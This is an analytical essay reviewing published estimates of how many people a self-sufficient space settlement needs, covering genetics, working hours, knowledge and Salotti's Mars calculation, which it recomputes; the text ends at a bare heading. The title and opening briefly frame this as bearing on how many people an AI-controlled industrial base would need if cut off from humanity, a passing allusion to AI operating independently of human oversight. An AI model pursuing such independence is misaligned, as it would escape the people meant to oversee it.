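# How many people an industrially self-sufficient space settlement would need, and what this implies for an AI-controlled industrial base

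## What self-sufficiency means and why the estimates are hard to compare

A space settlement is a place beyond Earth where people live permanently, whether on Mars, on the Moon, or inside a large artificial habitat. None exists yet. Everyone who has lived in space has relied on deliveries from Earth, and a settlement that did the same would die if they stopped. Engineers, anthropologists and at least one novelist have tried to estimate how many people a settlement would need to survive without deliveries. Their estimates range from about two dozen to a billion. The same question arises for an industrial base controlled by AI systems. How many people, if any, would it need if it could not trade with the rest of humanity?

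The smallest figure comes from *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023), which simulates a mining outpost on Mars. *Computing the Minimal Crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) looks for the smallest crew whose descendants could reach another star in good genetic health. In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020), the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti compares the hours of work needed to survive on Mars with the hours settlers have. *How To Industrialize Mars* (Handmer, 2018) gives a much larger number, about a million. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reviews older estimates for "world ships", hypothetical spacecraft that would carry whole communities between stars for centuries, including two estimates by the anthropologists John Moore and Cameron Smith. The largest figure comes from the novelist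 Charles Stross, who guessed in 2010 that maintaining present-day technology takes between 100 million and a billion people.

| People | Source | What they must sustain | Imports | Time horizon | How the author reached the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Arguello and colleagues, 2023 | An outpost of at least ten people | Food every 78 weeks | 28 years | Simulation of individual settlers |
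| 80–150 | Moore, 2003, as Hein and colleagues report him | A population without harmful inbreeding | None | Several centuries | Simulation of marriages, births and deaths |
| 98 | Marin and Beluffi, 2018 | The same, with no inbreeding at all | None | 6,300 years | 100 simulated voyages per crew size |
| 110 | Salotti, 2020 | Survival with simple industry, without computers or robots | None | Long term, no end date | Hours needed against hours available |
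| About 4,000 | Hein and colleagues, 2020 | A biologically and culturally healthy community | None | Several centuries | Judgement, from simulations and early farming villages |
| 14,000–44,000 | Smith, 2014, as Hein and colleagues report him | A breeding population of about 10,000 on arrival, even after a catastrophe | None | Several centuries | Population genetics |
| About 1 million | Handmer, 2018 | Full industry, including computers and rockets | None | Indefinite | Judgement, from today's countries and expected automation |
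| 100 million–1 billion | Stross, 2010 | Present-day technology | None | Indefinite | Judgement |

The estimates in the first column differ by a factor of millions, largely because they are estimates of different things, as the other columns show. Marin and Beluffi assume a working starship and count births, deaths and accidents. Salotti counts industrial work, but for settlers who live without the computers that Handmer wants built on Mars. Some of the numbers are also less certain than they look in a table. In the simulations by Arguello and colleagues, a starting crew of 22 held up but crews of 26 and 38 did not, and the team ran each size only five times, so it is hard to treat 22 as a threshold.

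### Making everything as fast as it breaks

*Industrial autarky* is the ability to use local materials to replace everything a settlement depends on at least as fast as it wears out. This test comes from Handmer, who argues that a thousand people with enough time could make any single thing on Mars. Making everything, year after year, before the old parts fail is a far larger job. The *critical population* is the smallest population at which industrial autarky is possible, for a given technology and a given list of products. It changes with technology. In one of Handmer's scenarios, it falls from a hundred million to one million in four decades.

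A self-sufficient settlement has to replace its machines as fast as they wear out. Suppose it runs on 10,000 machines that last ten years each, roughly the life Salotti gives for vehicles, computers and robots. About 1,000 wear out every year. If the settlers can build only 600 a year, the stock shrinks towards 6,000, the level at which yearly losses also equal 600. If they need all 10,000 to stay alive, they cannot sustain themselves, even though they know how to build every machine they own.

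The physicist Slava Turyshev writes this as a balance in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026):

change in working equipment per year = new equipment commissioned − (retirement rate × equipment in place)

In his reference case, builders who add 3,000 tonnes of equipment a year reach their target in about 13 years, or 9 if no equipment were retired. At 1,000 tonnes a year, they never reach the target.

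Surviving between deliveries and growing food are both easier than self-sufficiency, but can be mistaken for it. Handmer estimates that the International Space Station and Antarctic bases could last about a year without supplies, and some nuclear submarines perhaps five. Hein and colleagues cite a calculation that 0.45 square kilometres of artificial land could feed 500 people on a varied diet, but greenhouses also need pumps, glass and wiring. In Handmer's tentative order of production, food comes after oxygen, water, plastics, masonry and steel, and before advanced alloys, electronics, medicines and computers. A settlement could therefore feed itself before it could do most of the hard manufacturing.

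Autarky does not require reproducing the whole present-day economy. Handmer notes that Iceland's statistics office lists 4,468 categories of traded goods, nine of them for cranberry juice. Settlers can do without the juice, but not without anything that other products on the list depend on. Authors differ a good deal over how long the remaining *product list* is. Autarky also does not rule out trade. A settlement that could survive alone may still import whatever is cheaper to buy, so its trade figures cannot show whether it is self-sufficient.

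*Closure* is the share of a system's own parts, materials and energy that it can produce itself. (Handmer uses "closed" more loosely, for a place where labour and advanced technology are scarce.) It is a useful measure of progress if one specifies what is being counted, because closure by mass can rise quickly without bringing a settlement much closer to self-sufficiency. Handmer suggests that a robot arm could be 95 per cent plastic, so a settlement that made only the plastic would have 95 per cent closure for robot arms but could not build one. Turyshev works through an example of a pilot plant producing 100 tonnes of goods a year, which cuts ten years of deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419 but still needs imported inputs. He points out that extra structural material cannot replace a missing sensor or catalyst. The light, difficult items tend to come last, so the final few per cent of closure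 by mass may well take more people than all the rest.

### How long a stocked base can last

Stores make the distinction harder to see from outside. For any essential item, Turyshev gives the time a settlement can go without imports as

endurance = (usable stock − required minimum) ÷ net annual deficit

An item's net annual deficit is the amount the settlement permanently loses each year, plus the amount it ties up in growth, minus the amount it produces. If local production covers the losses and the growth, that item doesn't limit how long the settlement can last. The indispensable item that runs out first sets that limit.

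A hypothetical base, cut off from outside supply, grows 90 of the 100 tonnes of food its people eat each year. It has 200 tonnes in store and keeps 20 of them as a reserve, so its food will last (200 − 20) ÷ 10 = 18 years. It also has 400 spare control boards for its air and water systems. It uses 60 a year, can make none and needs at least 40 in hand, so the boards will last (400 − 40) ÷ 60 = 6 years. Five years after the cutoff, the people would be healthy and the greenhouses full, but the base would have only one year left. Starting with another 400 boards would have added less than seven years, whereas a workshop able to make 60 a year would have removed this limit and left food as the next constraint.

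The same calculation helps interpret the figure of 22. Arguello and colleagues start their outpost with 156 weeks of food for each settler, which would last three years without supply ships or a harvest. Their simulation runs for 28 years.

Annual totals can also make a settlement look more self-sufficient than it is, even when they balance. Turyshev considers a waste-water plant that breaks down for ten days in every 35. It has 25 days to treat 35 days of waste, so its capacity must be at least 35 ÷ 25 = 1.4 times the normal inflow, however large the holding tank. Settlers also have to find and repair a fault before the relevant store runs out, and they have anywhere from minutes for a loss of pressure to months for a failed crop. An estimate that only matches average work to average need will probably be too low.

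### People to reproduce, hours to work, specialists to remember

Even for a settlement with a fixed product list, "how many people?" is really three questions, and most authors answer one of them.

A closed population must be able to reproduce. Its members need partners who are not close relatives, and it needs enough people of the right ages to recover from an accident or an epidemic. Hein and colleagues conclude that this takes between 1,000 and 10,000 people, well above Marin and Beluffi's estimate of 98.

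A settlement also needs enough working hours. People sleep, eat, grow old and spend their first years producing nothing, and the remaining time has to cover everything the settlement must make, repair and look after. Salotti's 110 is an estimate of how many people would be needed to supply those hours.

A settlement also needs enough people to preserve its knowledge. Someone has to know how to refine silicon or set a broken leg, and has to teach a successor. Hein and colleagues list the population needed to pass knowledge down the generations as "unknown". Handmer treats a technology as knowledge spread across many people, with a minimum population below which they start to lose it. His example is Iceland, which has about 335,000 people, far more than any of the genetic estimates call for. He expects that if Iceland were cut off from trade, it would slide back to the living standards of the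 18th or 19th century as the petroleum ran out and then parts of the electrical grid failed. But Iceland also lacks commercial ore deposits and onshore oil, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of population size.

A hypothetical example shows how large the knowledge requirement could be. Suppose the product list calls for 3,000 distinct skills, each person can master two, and the settlement keeps three people with each skill in case of illness or death. It would then need 3,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 4,500 specialists, about forty times Salotti's figure, even if each of them had only an hour of work a day.

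The three requirements do not add up, because the same person can be a parent, a worker and a specialist. The largest of them governs:

critical population = the largest of (people to reproduce, people to supply the hours, people to hold the knowledge)

The three requirements interact somewhat, since raising and teaching children takes hours that a careful estimate of working time has to include. But an estimate of only one requirement gives at best a minimum for the whole population. Machines also affect the three unequally. Robots reduce the hours of work, and computers may reduce the number of specialists if they can apply a skill and not just store a description of it, but neither reduces inbreeding in a small population.

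### Enough people is not the same as the fewest possible

Existing countries are the obvious evidence for the larger estimates. Handmer finds that six of the thirty most populous could potentially make all advanced products themselves, including aircraft, computer components, large ships and rockets. The smallest of the six is South Korea, with 51 million people. If South Korea did all this alone, that would show that 51 million people are enough on Earth with the methods of 2018, but not that so many are necessary. Korean firms hire people to make money in a world where they can trade, and nobody there has been trying to find the smallest workforce that could keep every industry going.

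Handmer counts South Korea only as part of a larger East Asian bloc, and elsewhere in the same book he names Japan, with 127 million people, as probably the smallest nation able to make a sufficiently complete set of computer components. He also doesn't think South Korea would come close to surviving if it were moved to Mars, where so much of the work would take place in pressurised buildings or near-vacuum. A harsher environment reduces each worker's output and so raises the population that a given technology requires.

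The failures are no better as proof. Cuba (11 million), North Korea (25 million) and Iran (81 million) all have political reasons to want autarky, and Handmer thinks they are highly unlikely to achieve it. But Iran has 30 million more people than South Korea, so population alone cannot explain the difference between them.

Estimators can also start from the settlement's production lines. The *minimum crew* of a line is the fewest people who can run it at all, however little it produces. Adding up the minimum crews of every line a settlement needs gives a lower limit on the number of people, since with fewer some line would stand idle. This limit applies only to that design. If 200 lines need 20 people each, the total is 4,000. If half of those lines can run in alternate months, so that one crew serves two of them, the total drops to 3,000. An engineer who replaces a steel part with a plastic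 one may also eliminate a line.

The same condition applies to simulated populations. Marin and Beluffi found that 98 people were enough in a simulation that limited parents to ages 32 to 40 and forbade all inbreeding. They say a smaller crew would be enough if some inbreeding were acceptable. They also call 98 a lower limit because they left out mutation and genetic drift, which might raise the number.

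Proving that a settlement strictly needs a given number of people would require ruling out every design that manages with fewer, including fully automated ones. No one whose estimate is in the table has done that. Handmer dismissed the fully automated city as science fiction in 2018, but he accepted that its critical population would be zero and that physics does not forbid it, since living things already copy themselves.

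## Minimums set by reproduction, accidents and crew behaviour

Several of the smallest published estimates cover births, accidents or crew behaviour, but not industry. Most come from research on interstellar voyages. In *HERITAGE*, Marin (2017) introduced the program that later produced the figure of 98. He assumed that the ship would run automatically or need only very simple human intervention.

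### Inbreeding and effective population size

Geneticists measure inbreeding with a coefficient, F. It is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene are identical because both came from the same ancestor. Marin calculates it by adding up a contribution from every ancestor the parents share:

F = sum over shared ancestors of (1/2)^(P + M + 1)

Here P and M are the numbers of generations from the father and the mother back to that ancestor. First cousins share two grandparents, each two generations back from both cousins, so their child has F = 2 × (1/2)^5 = 6.25 per cent. For the child of a brother and sister, F is 25 per cent. Marin says harmful effects begin at about 5 per cent. His program halves the life expectancy of any child with F above 10 per cent, though he says the true penalty in humans is unclear.

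In a closed population, F rises even if nobody marries a cousin, because everyone slowly becomes related to everyone else. The speed depends on the *effective population size*, Ne, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate. Ne is usually well below the headcount, because some people never have children and others have many. Each generation loses a fraction 1/(2Ne) of the remaining diversity. With an Ne of 50, the loss is 1 per cent a generation, about 5 per cent over five generations, and 83 per cent over 175 generations, roughly the length of Marin and Beluffi's voyage. With an Ne of 500, the loss over 175 generations is 16 per cent.

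Those two sizes come from the "50/500 rule", which Ian Franklin and Michael Soulé proposed in 1980 and conservation biologists still use as a rule of thumb. According to Planet Pailly's *What's the minimum viable population of a space colony* (2017), inbreeding threatens a population below 50 in the near term, and a population below 500 faces extinction in the long term. In Marin's version, 50 hand-picked settlers or 500 random ones are enough for a century, and the number needed rises in proportion to the length of the trip. A 6,300-year voyage would then need 3,150 hand-picked people, 32 times the number he and Beluffi later arrived at.

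### How Marin and Beluffi reached 98

Their program gives each member of the crew an age, a date of death and a chance of being infertile (10 per cent for women, 15 per cent for men). For each year of the voyage, it removes the people who have reached their date of death, removes a few others at random to represent accidents, and pairs women of the permitted age with random men. A fertile pair has a 75 per cent chance of conceiving that year, provided the child's F would be within the limit. Couples do not stay together, which mixes the genes of a small crew more thoroughly than marriage would.

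Marin and Beluffi first tried fixed rules, under which women had two children on average, between the ages of 35 and 40. A crew of 150 died out about a tenth of the way into the voyage. A crew of 14,000, 93 times as large, lasted only about twice as long, until about year 1,300. An average allowance of two children does not replace a generation in which some people are infertile or die young, and when a population shrinks by the same fraction each generation, starting with more people adds little time.

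They then made the rule depend on the headcount. The ship holds 500 people, and the target population is 450. Below the target, women may have three children on average. At the target, new conceptions stop until deaths make room. Even this failed when only people aged 35 to 40 could become parents, because after a few centuries too few of the crew were that age at any one time. It worked with a range of 33 to 40, and they settled on 32 to 40.

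Most of the remaining difficulty came from the ban on inbreeding. Without a ban, a starting crew of 150 completed the voyage, and about a tenth of its descendants were inbred, on average about as much as the children of first cousins. Starting crews of 60 also completed the voyage if the limit on the inbreeding coefficient, F, was 10 per cent. When Marin and Beluffi lowered the limit to zero, about three voyages in ten failed. In a sample of ten voyages, every failure came in the first thousand years, when the crew either grew quickly and filled the ship or ran out of permissible partners.

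Under the zero limit, crews of 50 succeeded about half the time, crews of 68 or more succeeded 94 to 98 per cent of the time, and a crew of 98 succeeded in all 100 voyages. The results for crews of 68 and 98 therefore differ by only a few simulated voyages. A crew with a true failure rate of one voyage in fifty would still have a 13 per cent chance of completing 100 in a row.

The zero limit also can't be literal. Everyone's family tree has 128 places seven generations back, but there were only 98 founders, so within three centuries some founders must appear more than once in every tree. The program must have excluded only closer relatives. It also doesn't model the loss of genetic diversity, which would be about a third over the whole voyage for a ship of 450 people with an effective population size of, say, 200.

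The simulated disaster is also fairly mild. It kills 30 per cent of the crew in year 2,500, when any surviving population has long since filled the ship and can absorb the loss. Marin and Beluffi say an earlier or deadlier disaster could be fatal, but they did not explore this in detail.

For a settlement, the more useful number may be 450, the population that lasts for millennia, rather than the 98 people who start the voyage. Their habitat is built and equipped for 500 before departure. Settlers on Mars would have to build room for the extra people themselves, or have it built before they arrived.

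### Why Moore and Smith disagree by a factor of a hundred

John Moore based his estimate on ETHNOPOP, a program he had developed to study how small prehistoric groups spread across the world. His crew would consist of young, childless married couples who waited until late in the woman's fertile years to have children. Waiting keeps families small and generations long, which slows the loss of genetic diversity. It also bunches the crew into age groups, so that fewer people at any time are too young or too old to work. University of Florida's *Distant space travel better conducted as family affair* (2002) reports that Moore also chose families because he thought they already have the organisation and motivation for a trip of 200 years or more.

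Accounts of Moore's number vary. Marin gives 150 to 180 people for a 200-year voyage, while Hein and colleagues give 80 to 150. New Scientist's *"Magic number" for space pioneers calculated* gives 160, which could be halved to 80 with "some social engineering". That is probably where Hein and colleagues' 80 comes from. When Marin simulated a crew of 150 under Moore's rules, with a disaster in year 75, only 56 people were left after 200 years, and a fifth of them were inbred. In a longer simulation, the crew died out around year 470.

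In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), Cameron Smith worked backward from the population he wanted at the destination. He assumed a voyage of about 150 years, or five generations, and allowed for mutation, the random loss of genes and at least one severe catastrophe. He concluded that 14,000 to 44,000 people could survive the voyage in good health and recommended 40,000, with an effective population of 23,400. When Marin simulated a population of 14,000 over 200 years, about 6,200 people remained at the end, almost none of them inbred.

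According to Hein and colleagues, Smith's own simulations suggested that a smaller crew of about 2,000 people could survive for some centuries, and he accepted that any population "over 100 or so" would avoid some of the main problems. He wanted a larger crew as a safety margin. Space.com's *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* quotes him asking an audience whether they wanted to "just squeak by" or to "go in good health".

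Smith and Marin both helped write the world-ships paper, so its explanation of the spread is partly their own. One reason is that the estimates treat catastrophe differently. Moore had in mind hunter-gatherers, who could move to new land after a local disaster, whereas people on a ship have nowhere to go. In one simulation for Smith's study, several separate villages started with 1,000 people each. A random catastrophe hit one village and left so few people of the right ages and sexes that the survivors struggled to find partners, and the village collapsed.

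Moore's evidence also came from groups that were never closed: bands of one or two hundred people that lasted for thousands of years but married into neighbouring bands. Marin and Beluffi's number was low for a different reason. Each additional person adds mass to the ship, so they looked for the smallest crew that could work, whereas Smith looked for one he would feel comfortable sending.

People in a Mars settlement cut off from Earth could not marry outsiders or flee elsewhere, so on those two points Smith's assumptions fit the settlement better than Moore's. Launch mass would constrain it less than it constrains a starship, because most of the eventual population could be born on Mars.

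Hein and colleagues now regard Moore's figure as probably too low and Smith's upper figures as too high. They suggest dividing the population into villages of about 1,000 people, which could trade and intermarry but also quarantine themselves during an epidemic. They support that size with a list of early farming villages, whose populations average 1,088 but range from 18 to 6,000. This evidence has some of the weakness they find in Moore's, because the farming villages also had neighbours a few kilometres away. On a ship with several villages, the other villages would partly replace those neighbours, which is a reason to give the ship's total of about 4,000 more weight than the figure for any single village.

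### The Mars outpost of 22

In 2023, Arguello and colleagues modelled a Mars mining outpost to study how stress and personality, rather than genetics, affect a small crew. They divided the settlers equally among four types, Agreeable, Social, Reactive and Neurotic, with starting coping scores that run from 0.98 down to 0.84. Each week the settlers move about, meet each other and pair up for tasks that need a certain combination of two skills. Accidents destroy half of the outpost's stock of one resource, and supply ships sometimes fail to arrive. Both reduce the settlers' ability to cope.

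The team set the survival threshold at ten people, reasoning that the outpost has four continuous tasks (air, water, food and waste), each needing two skills, and must also handle emergencies. The population could fall below ten if it recovered within about a year and a half, the interval between supply ships. They first tried starting crews from 10 to 170 in steps of ten, and all those above 50 stayed above the threshold for the full 28 years. They then tried crews from 10 to 50 in steps of four. Crews of 10, 14 and 18 failed, results were mixed from 22 to 38, and every size from 42 upwards passed. If the model has a minimum crew size, the low forties are therefore a better guess than 22. The press reported the smaller number, for example in Inquirer Technology's *Mars colony only needs 22 people, says study*.

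Only the Agreeable type survived to the end in every run. This follows fairly directly from the inputs, since Agreeable settlers start with the highest coping scores, while Neurotic ones gain the least from company and lose the most under strain. The result also shows how much the outpost relied on newcomers. Dividing 22 people equally among the types gives five or six Agreeable settlers, so if only that type was left after 28 years, an outpost of ten or more must have gained some of its people from later arrivals. The model allows four to arrive with each supply ship.

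Arguello and colleagues are inconsistent about local production. They list it among their assumptions and give the settlers production tasks, but when discussing the results they say they assumed no local air, water or food and supplied the settlers from stores and deliveries instead. Either way, the food supply depends on Earth, so the model gives no minimum for a settlement cut off from it.

### How far the genetic floor limits an industrial settlement

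These simulations leave out manufacturing, such as making pumps or computer chips. Marin and Beluffi's program would give the same minimum of 98 people for a ship with ten kinds of spare part as for one with ten thousand, so the result's closeness to Salotti's 110 is a coincidence. Marin leaves out operation and maintenance because he doubts that a crew could be sure of teaching each new generation to run a complex ship.

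The genetic estimates still matter for any settlement meant to be permanent. Even if 40 people could run a complete industry, a closed population would need several hundred people, and more likely a few thousand, to stay healthy for centuries.

Stored sperm, eggs or embryos would lower this genetic minimum a good deal. Marin argues that even a tiny crew could carry enough frozen material to prevent inbreeding over long periods. Stored sperm would be the simplest option, since in vitro fertilisation is complex and might not suit a small ship. But the settlers would still need enough women of childbearing age to recover from a bad decade, and they would have to keep the freezers cold. The settlement would also have to make the freezers and their spare parts, so it would need fewer people for reproduction but somewhat more industry.

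How long the settlement must last matters just as much. A population with an effective size of 50 loses about 5 per cent of its genetic diversity over five generations, a loss that careful choice of partners could probably make tolerable. If a base has to last only for its first crew's lifetime, it needs no children and so has no genetic minimum.

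## The case for about a hundred people

Salotti's estimate of 110 people is the lowest of those that include an industry. In his scenario, a group on Mars stops receiving supplies, perhaps because a war has destroyed the launch sites, the settlers have declared independence, or a new government no longer wants to pay. The group has a working base but has to replace everything in it from Martian materials as it wears out. Salotti asks whether the settlers have enough hours in the year to do so.

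### Comparing hours needed with hours available

Salotti reduces survival to one inequality:

hours of work needed < hours of work available

The right-hand side is the *working-time capacity*, the hours a population can work in a year. He measures both sides over a Martian year, which lasts 687 Earth days, or 16,487 hours. He subtracts a third for sleep, a twelfth for eating, washing and resting, and another quarter because young children don't work and the oldest and youngest workers get less done. Everything else counts as work, including cooking, child care, meetings and sport.

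To estimate the hours needed, Salotti starts with a single settler who has to do every task alone, from growing vegetables to smelting iron. When n people share a task, he divides the lone settler's hours by a *sharing factor*, usually n raised to a power α between 0 and 1:

hours per person for a task = hours for one settler alone ÷ n^α

If α is 0, living in a group saves no time, and if α is 1, the whole group needs no more hours than one settler would alone. The minimum population is the smallest n at which each person's total hours across all tasks fall below that person's capacity.

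Salotti's treatment of oxygen is an example of how he chooses α. A hundred people can breathe air from the same electrolysis plant, which has to be larger than a lone settler's but doesn't take a hundred times as much work to build and run. Salotti estimates a sharing factor of 25 at 100 people, and 100^0.7 is about 25, so he sets α at 0.7. His lone settler spends 380 hours a year managing air. With 100 settlers, this falls to about 15 hours each, or about 1,500 in total, roughly four times what the lone settler spends.

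Other tasks benefit less from a larger population. More people need more food, so farming gets an α of only 0.3. Child care gets the same value, because every baby has to be fed but one adult can watch as many as 20 children while they play or sleep. The sharing factor also covers specialisation. Salotti suggests that ten specialised builders might put up a habitat 20 times as fast as one person doing everything, which halves the hours per person.

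### What the settlers make

Salotti limits the settlers' work by assuming simple technology. They all live under one dome, in air that is 80 per cent oxygen at about a third of Earth's air pressure. They grow food in soil in glass greenhouses with iron frames and reflectors, so they don't need LEDs or the chemicals for hydroponics. They get water from ice and clean it with natural filters. Solar cells provide electricity, methane from plant matter runs the engines, and solar furnaces provide heat.

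In their workshops, the settlers make iron goods (including simple vehicles), glass, ceramics, solar cells, a substitute for concrete, and clothes, which have to include spacesuits. They make no computers or robots.

In an earlier conference paper of the same title, from June 2019, Salotti accepts that computers and robots would greatly increase productivity, but argues that making them would require too many additional industries. His 2020 paper leaves open whether they would save more work than they require, and assumes that the settlers can manage without them.

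The settlers also accept some hardship. They might choose sunlit windows over full shielding from radiation, which would lower their life expectancy by perhaps three to five years. Once they have saved enough ore, iron, food and tools, volunteers leave to found another base with new industries. Salotti expects that building a modern society this way would take centuries.

### Where the hours go

Salotti lists 31 activities in five domains, with hours and a sharing factor for each. The totals below, in hours per person per Martian year, are sums of his entries and do not appear in his paper.

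| Domain | One settler alone | Each of 110 settlers | Share at 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem (air, water, waste, food) | 6,770 | 773 | 11% |
| Energy | 6,960 | 415 | 6% |
| Industry | 30,122 | 1,795 | 26% |
| Building | 6,020 | 605 | 9% |
| Social activities | 8,820 | 3,192 | 47% |
| All five | 58,692 | 6,780 | |

The lone settler would need to work 58,692 hours in a year that has 16,487. Half of this work is industrial, but industrial work is easily shared. With 110 people, each person's share of it is a seventeenth of what the lone settler would face, whereas health care per person, with an α of 0.1, falls by little more than a third. *Household labour*, the work of feeding, housing, teaching and caring for the population itself, then takes up well over half of the hours.

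If the settlers spend only a third of their time on energy and industry, Salotti can be somewhat wrong about mining or glassmaking without changing the total much, which is one of the better arguments for a low number. He also leaves room for tasks he may have forgotten by giving each domain an entry for "other activities, including innovation". Together these entries make up 22 per cent of the lone settler's hours.

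If a full-time worker does 2,000 hours per Earth year, the hours in Salotti's tables amount to about ten full-time workers producing metal, ten shaping it, ten in the chemical industry, seven in mining and seven in farming. About three make solar cells, three make glass and ceramics, and three make all the clothes. Between two and three full-time teachers serve about 22 children under ten and everyone who has to learn a trade.

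### Recalculating the minimum

At the minimum population, the hours needed should equal the hours available, but the numbers printed in the paper don't match. Salotti gives the working-time capacity as 31.25 per cent of living time, or 5,152 hours per person, while the tables require 6,780 hours per person at 110 people. With a capacity of 5,152 hours, the minimum population would be about 250.

The printed capacity is almost certainly a slip. Salotti gets 31.25 per cent by multiplying 41.7 per cent by 0.75, but 41.7 per cent is the share of time that people spend sleeping, eating and washing. The other 58.3 per cent is available for work, and multiplying that by 0.75 gives 43.75 per cent, or 7,213 hours, and a minimum of 93 people.

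The remaining difference between 93 and 110 seems to come from sport and culture. Salotti's text sets aside a twelfth of living time for them, or 1,374 hours, but his table has only 940. With 1,374, the requirement at 110 people rises to 7,214 hours, about one hour more than the capacity. Social activities then take up 50 per cent of the total, which matches the half that Salotti reports. He therefore probably calculated 110 correctly and misprinted two of the inputs. His paper of June 2019 also supports this. It gives a capacity of around 4,000 hours per Earth year, which is closer to the 3,835 hours from a share of 43.75 per cent than to the 2,739 hours from 31.25 per cent.

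The hours in the tables are labelled only "annual", so it is slightly uncertain whether they are per Martian year or per Earth year. Most of the entries are round numbers multiplied by 1.88, the length of a Martian year in Earth years (940 is 500 × 1.88, and 5,640 is 3,000 × 1.88), so Salotti seems to have estimated hours per Earth year and converted them to hours per Martian year. If the entries were hours per Earth year, the minimum would be close to 700 people.

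Salotti's list of publications up to 2025 includes no correction and no revised number of settlers. His later work on survival is mostly about asteroid and comet impacts and long-term shelters.

A capacity of 7,213 hours means 98 hours per Earth week for each productive adult. Around 49 of those hours would go to production (farming, energy, industry and building), and the other 49 to children, health, meals, meetings, sport and culture. People could probably keep this up, although it leaves them no free time beyond what Salotti counts as culture, sport or rest.

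### How much the answer moves

Salotti gives a 95 per cent range for most of his inputs, which he chose by judgement. For most energy and industry tasks, α is 0.6 plus or minus 0.15, and for the rest the range is wider. The table below shows how the minimum number of people changes under each reading of the paper when α is 0.45, the lower end of the narrower range. Only the minimum of 110 is Salotti's own.

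| Hours available per person | Hours for sport and culture | Minimum with α = 0.6 | Minimum with α = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,213 (corrected) | 1,374 (text) | 110 | about 260 |
| 7,213 (corrected) | 940 (table) | 93 | about 220 |
| 5,152 (as printed) | 940 (table) | about 250 | about 650 |
| 5,152 (as printed) | 1,374 (text) | about 330 | about 890 |

Lowering the exponent by 0.15 halves the sharing factor at 100 people, from 16 to 8. Each person in a settlement of a hundred would then spend an eighth of the time a lone settler would need to make iron, rather than a sixteenth. Nobody has measured which figure is right, because no one has run a Martian iron industry, alone or with a hundred people. If α is 0.75 instead, the minimum falls to 67, so on the corrected reading his own range for these exponents gives a minimum anywhere from 67 to about 260 people.

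The hours affect the minimum population about as much as the exponents do. Doubling the lone settler's hours for energy and industry raises the minimum from 110 people to about 220. Salotti's estimate for metal production is 5,640 hours plus or minus 3,800, so those hours could be two thirds higher.

The minimum changes so much because each extra person saves the others little time. At around 110 settlers, adding one more saves each of the others about 22 hours a year, out of more than 7,000. If Salotti has underestimated the total work by even a few per cent, the settlement would need many extra people to make up the difference.

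Some of the exponents are also hard to reconcile with his explanations. He gives building a habitat as an example of a task with an α of 0.3, but his table uses 0.7 for constructing new buildings. Using 0.3 instead would raise the minimum only to about 120. The difference may be justified, because people share a building as well as the work of constructing it.

### Whether the hours are realistic

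The most serious objection to the estimate is that Salotti had to guess how long a lone settler would take to do each task. His earlier guesses were much higher. In June 2019 he used a single number for all the work needed to support one person, which he varied from 100,000 to 400,000 hours per Earth year, and reported minimum populations of 100 to 10,000. (His published optimistic inputs give about 350 people, not 100.) The 2020 tables add up to about 31,000 hours per Earth year, less than a third of his lowest earlier figure.

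The minimum fell because the 2020 paper assumes fewer hours of work. A shorter product list doesn't obviously explain the reduction, because the 2019 paper also left out computers and robots. Nor do more generous assumptions about sharing, since the 2020 sharing factors at 110 people, averaged over all tasks, are equivalent to an α of about 0.45, compared with 0.5 and 0.55 in 2019. If 100,000 hours were right and all the additional work were industrial, the 2020 model would require about 600 people.

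The later estimate is better founded in that Salotti built it up task by task, so an engineer who disagrees about glassmaking can change that entry and redo the sum. But breaking a guess into 31 smaller guesses makes it more accurate only if the smaller ones are easier to get right. They probably are for familiar tasks such as preparing meals, but this is much less clear for a Martian chemical industry, to which Salotti assigns the same 5,640 hours as metal production.

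Salotti (2019), in *Parametric equation for the settlement of mars*, applied the same kind of equation to more advanced societies. He was mainly interested in how much cargo a growing settlement would need from Earth each year:

cargo = k × n × (r ÷ n^α − w)

Here r is the work needed to support one person alone, w is the hours each settler can work, and k converts the shortfall in hours into tonnes of cargo. Cargo falls to zero when the settlers have enough hours to make everything themselves. For a modern society with computers and robots, he set r at a million hours a year, w at 2,000 and α at 0.54, which gives about 100,000 people. An α of 0.52 gives 155,000 people, and 0.6 gives about 31,000.

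For a "frugal" society with the technology of 1950 to 1970, he halved r to 500,000 hours. The equation then gives about 27,600 people for self-sufficiency. (He mentions 27,000 as the size at which deliveries would peak, but with his inputs they peak at about 6,500.) Part of the gap between 27,600 and 110 comes from which working hours are counted, since 2,000 hours covers only a normal job. Using the 3,835 hours implied by the 2020 paper reduces the frugal society to about 8,300 people. Most of the remaining gap comes from the assumption that each person's needs take 31,000 hours to meet rather than 500,000.

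In the same paper, Salotti found that a settlement of 100 people could survive only if the required hours were about ten times lower than in his other scenarios. He thought this might be possible, with very simple tools, for people who spent most of their time farming and extracting water and had very little labour left for industry, medicine or administration. In his 2020 tables, by contrast, farming and water take up about 4 per cent of the settlement's hours, industry 26 per cent and health care 14 per cent. If his 2019 description is closer to the truth, a hundred people might survive on Mars for a time, but they would struggle to replace their solar cells.

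### Solar cells and spacesuits without computers

Salotti admits that making solar cells and spacesuits without modern tools would be difficult, but assumes, with some justification, that the settlers would find a way. Silicates are common in Martian sand, and he suggests that the settlers could use less pure materials to avoid complicated chemistry. He expects solar cells to last about fifteen years, so the settlers would have to replace only a fifteenth of them each Earth year. He points out that people built rockets and spacesuits in the 1950s and 1960s, when computers were rare or very simple.

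The historical example shows that an industrial society can make a spacesuit without modern computers, but not that a settlement of 110 can. Salotti's own equation gave a population 250 times larger for the technology of that period. The settlers would have to make airtight fabric, seals, valves and a clear visor with about three full-time workers, who also make everyone's ordinary clothes. The twenty or thirty people in metalworking and the chemical industry would give some help, but they would also be supplying every other part of the settlement.

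The formula also lets work shrink smoothly with the population, whereas a real production line has a minimum crew. Salotti recognises that sharing factors can change in steps, for example when a settlement outgrows one life-support system and has to build another, but he uses smooth curves for simplicity. The smooth curves probably make his estimate too low, unless the same few people can run several lines in turn.

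### Accidents and reserves

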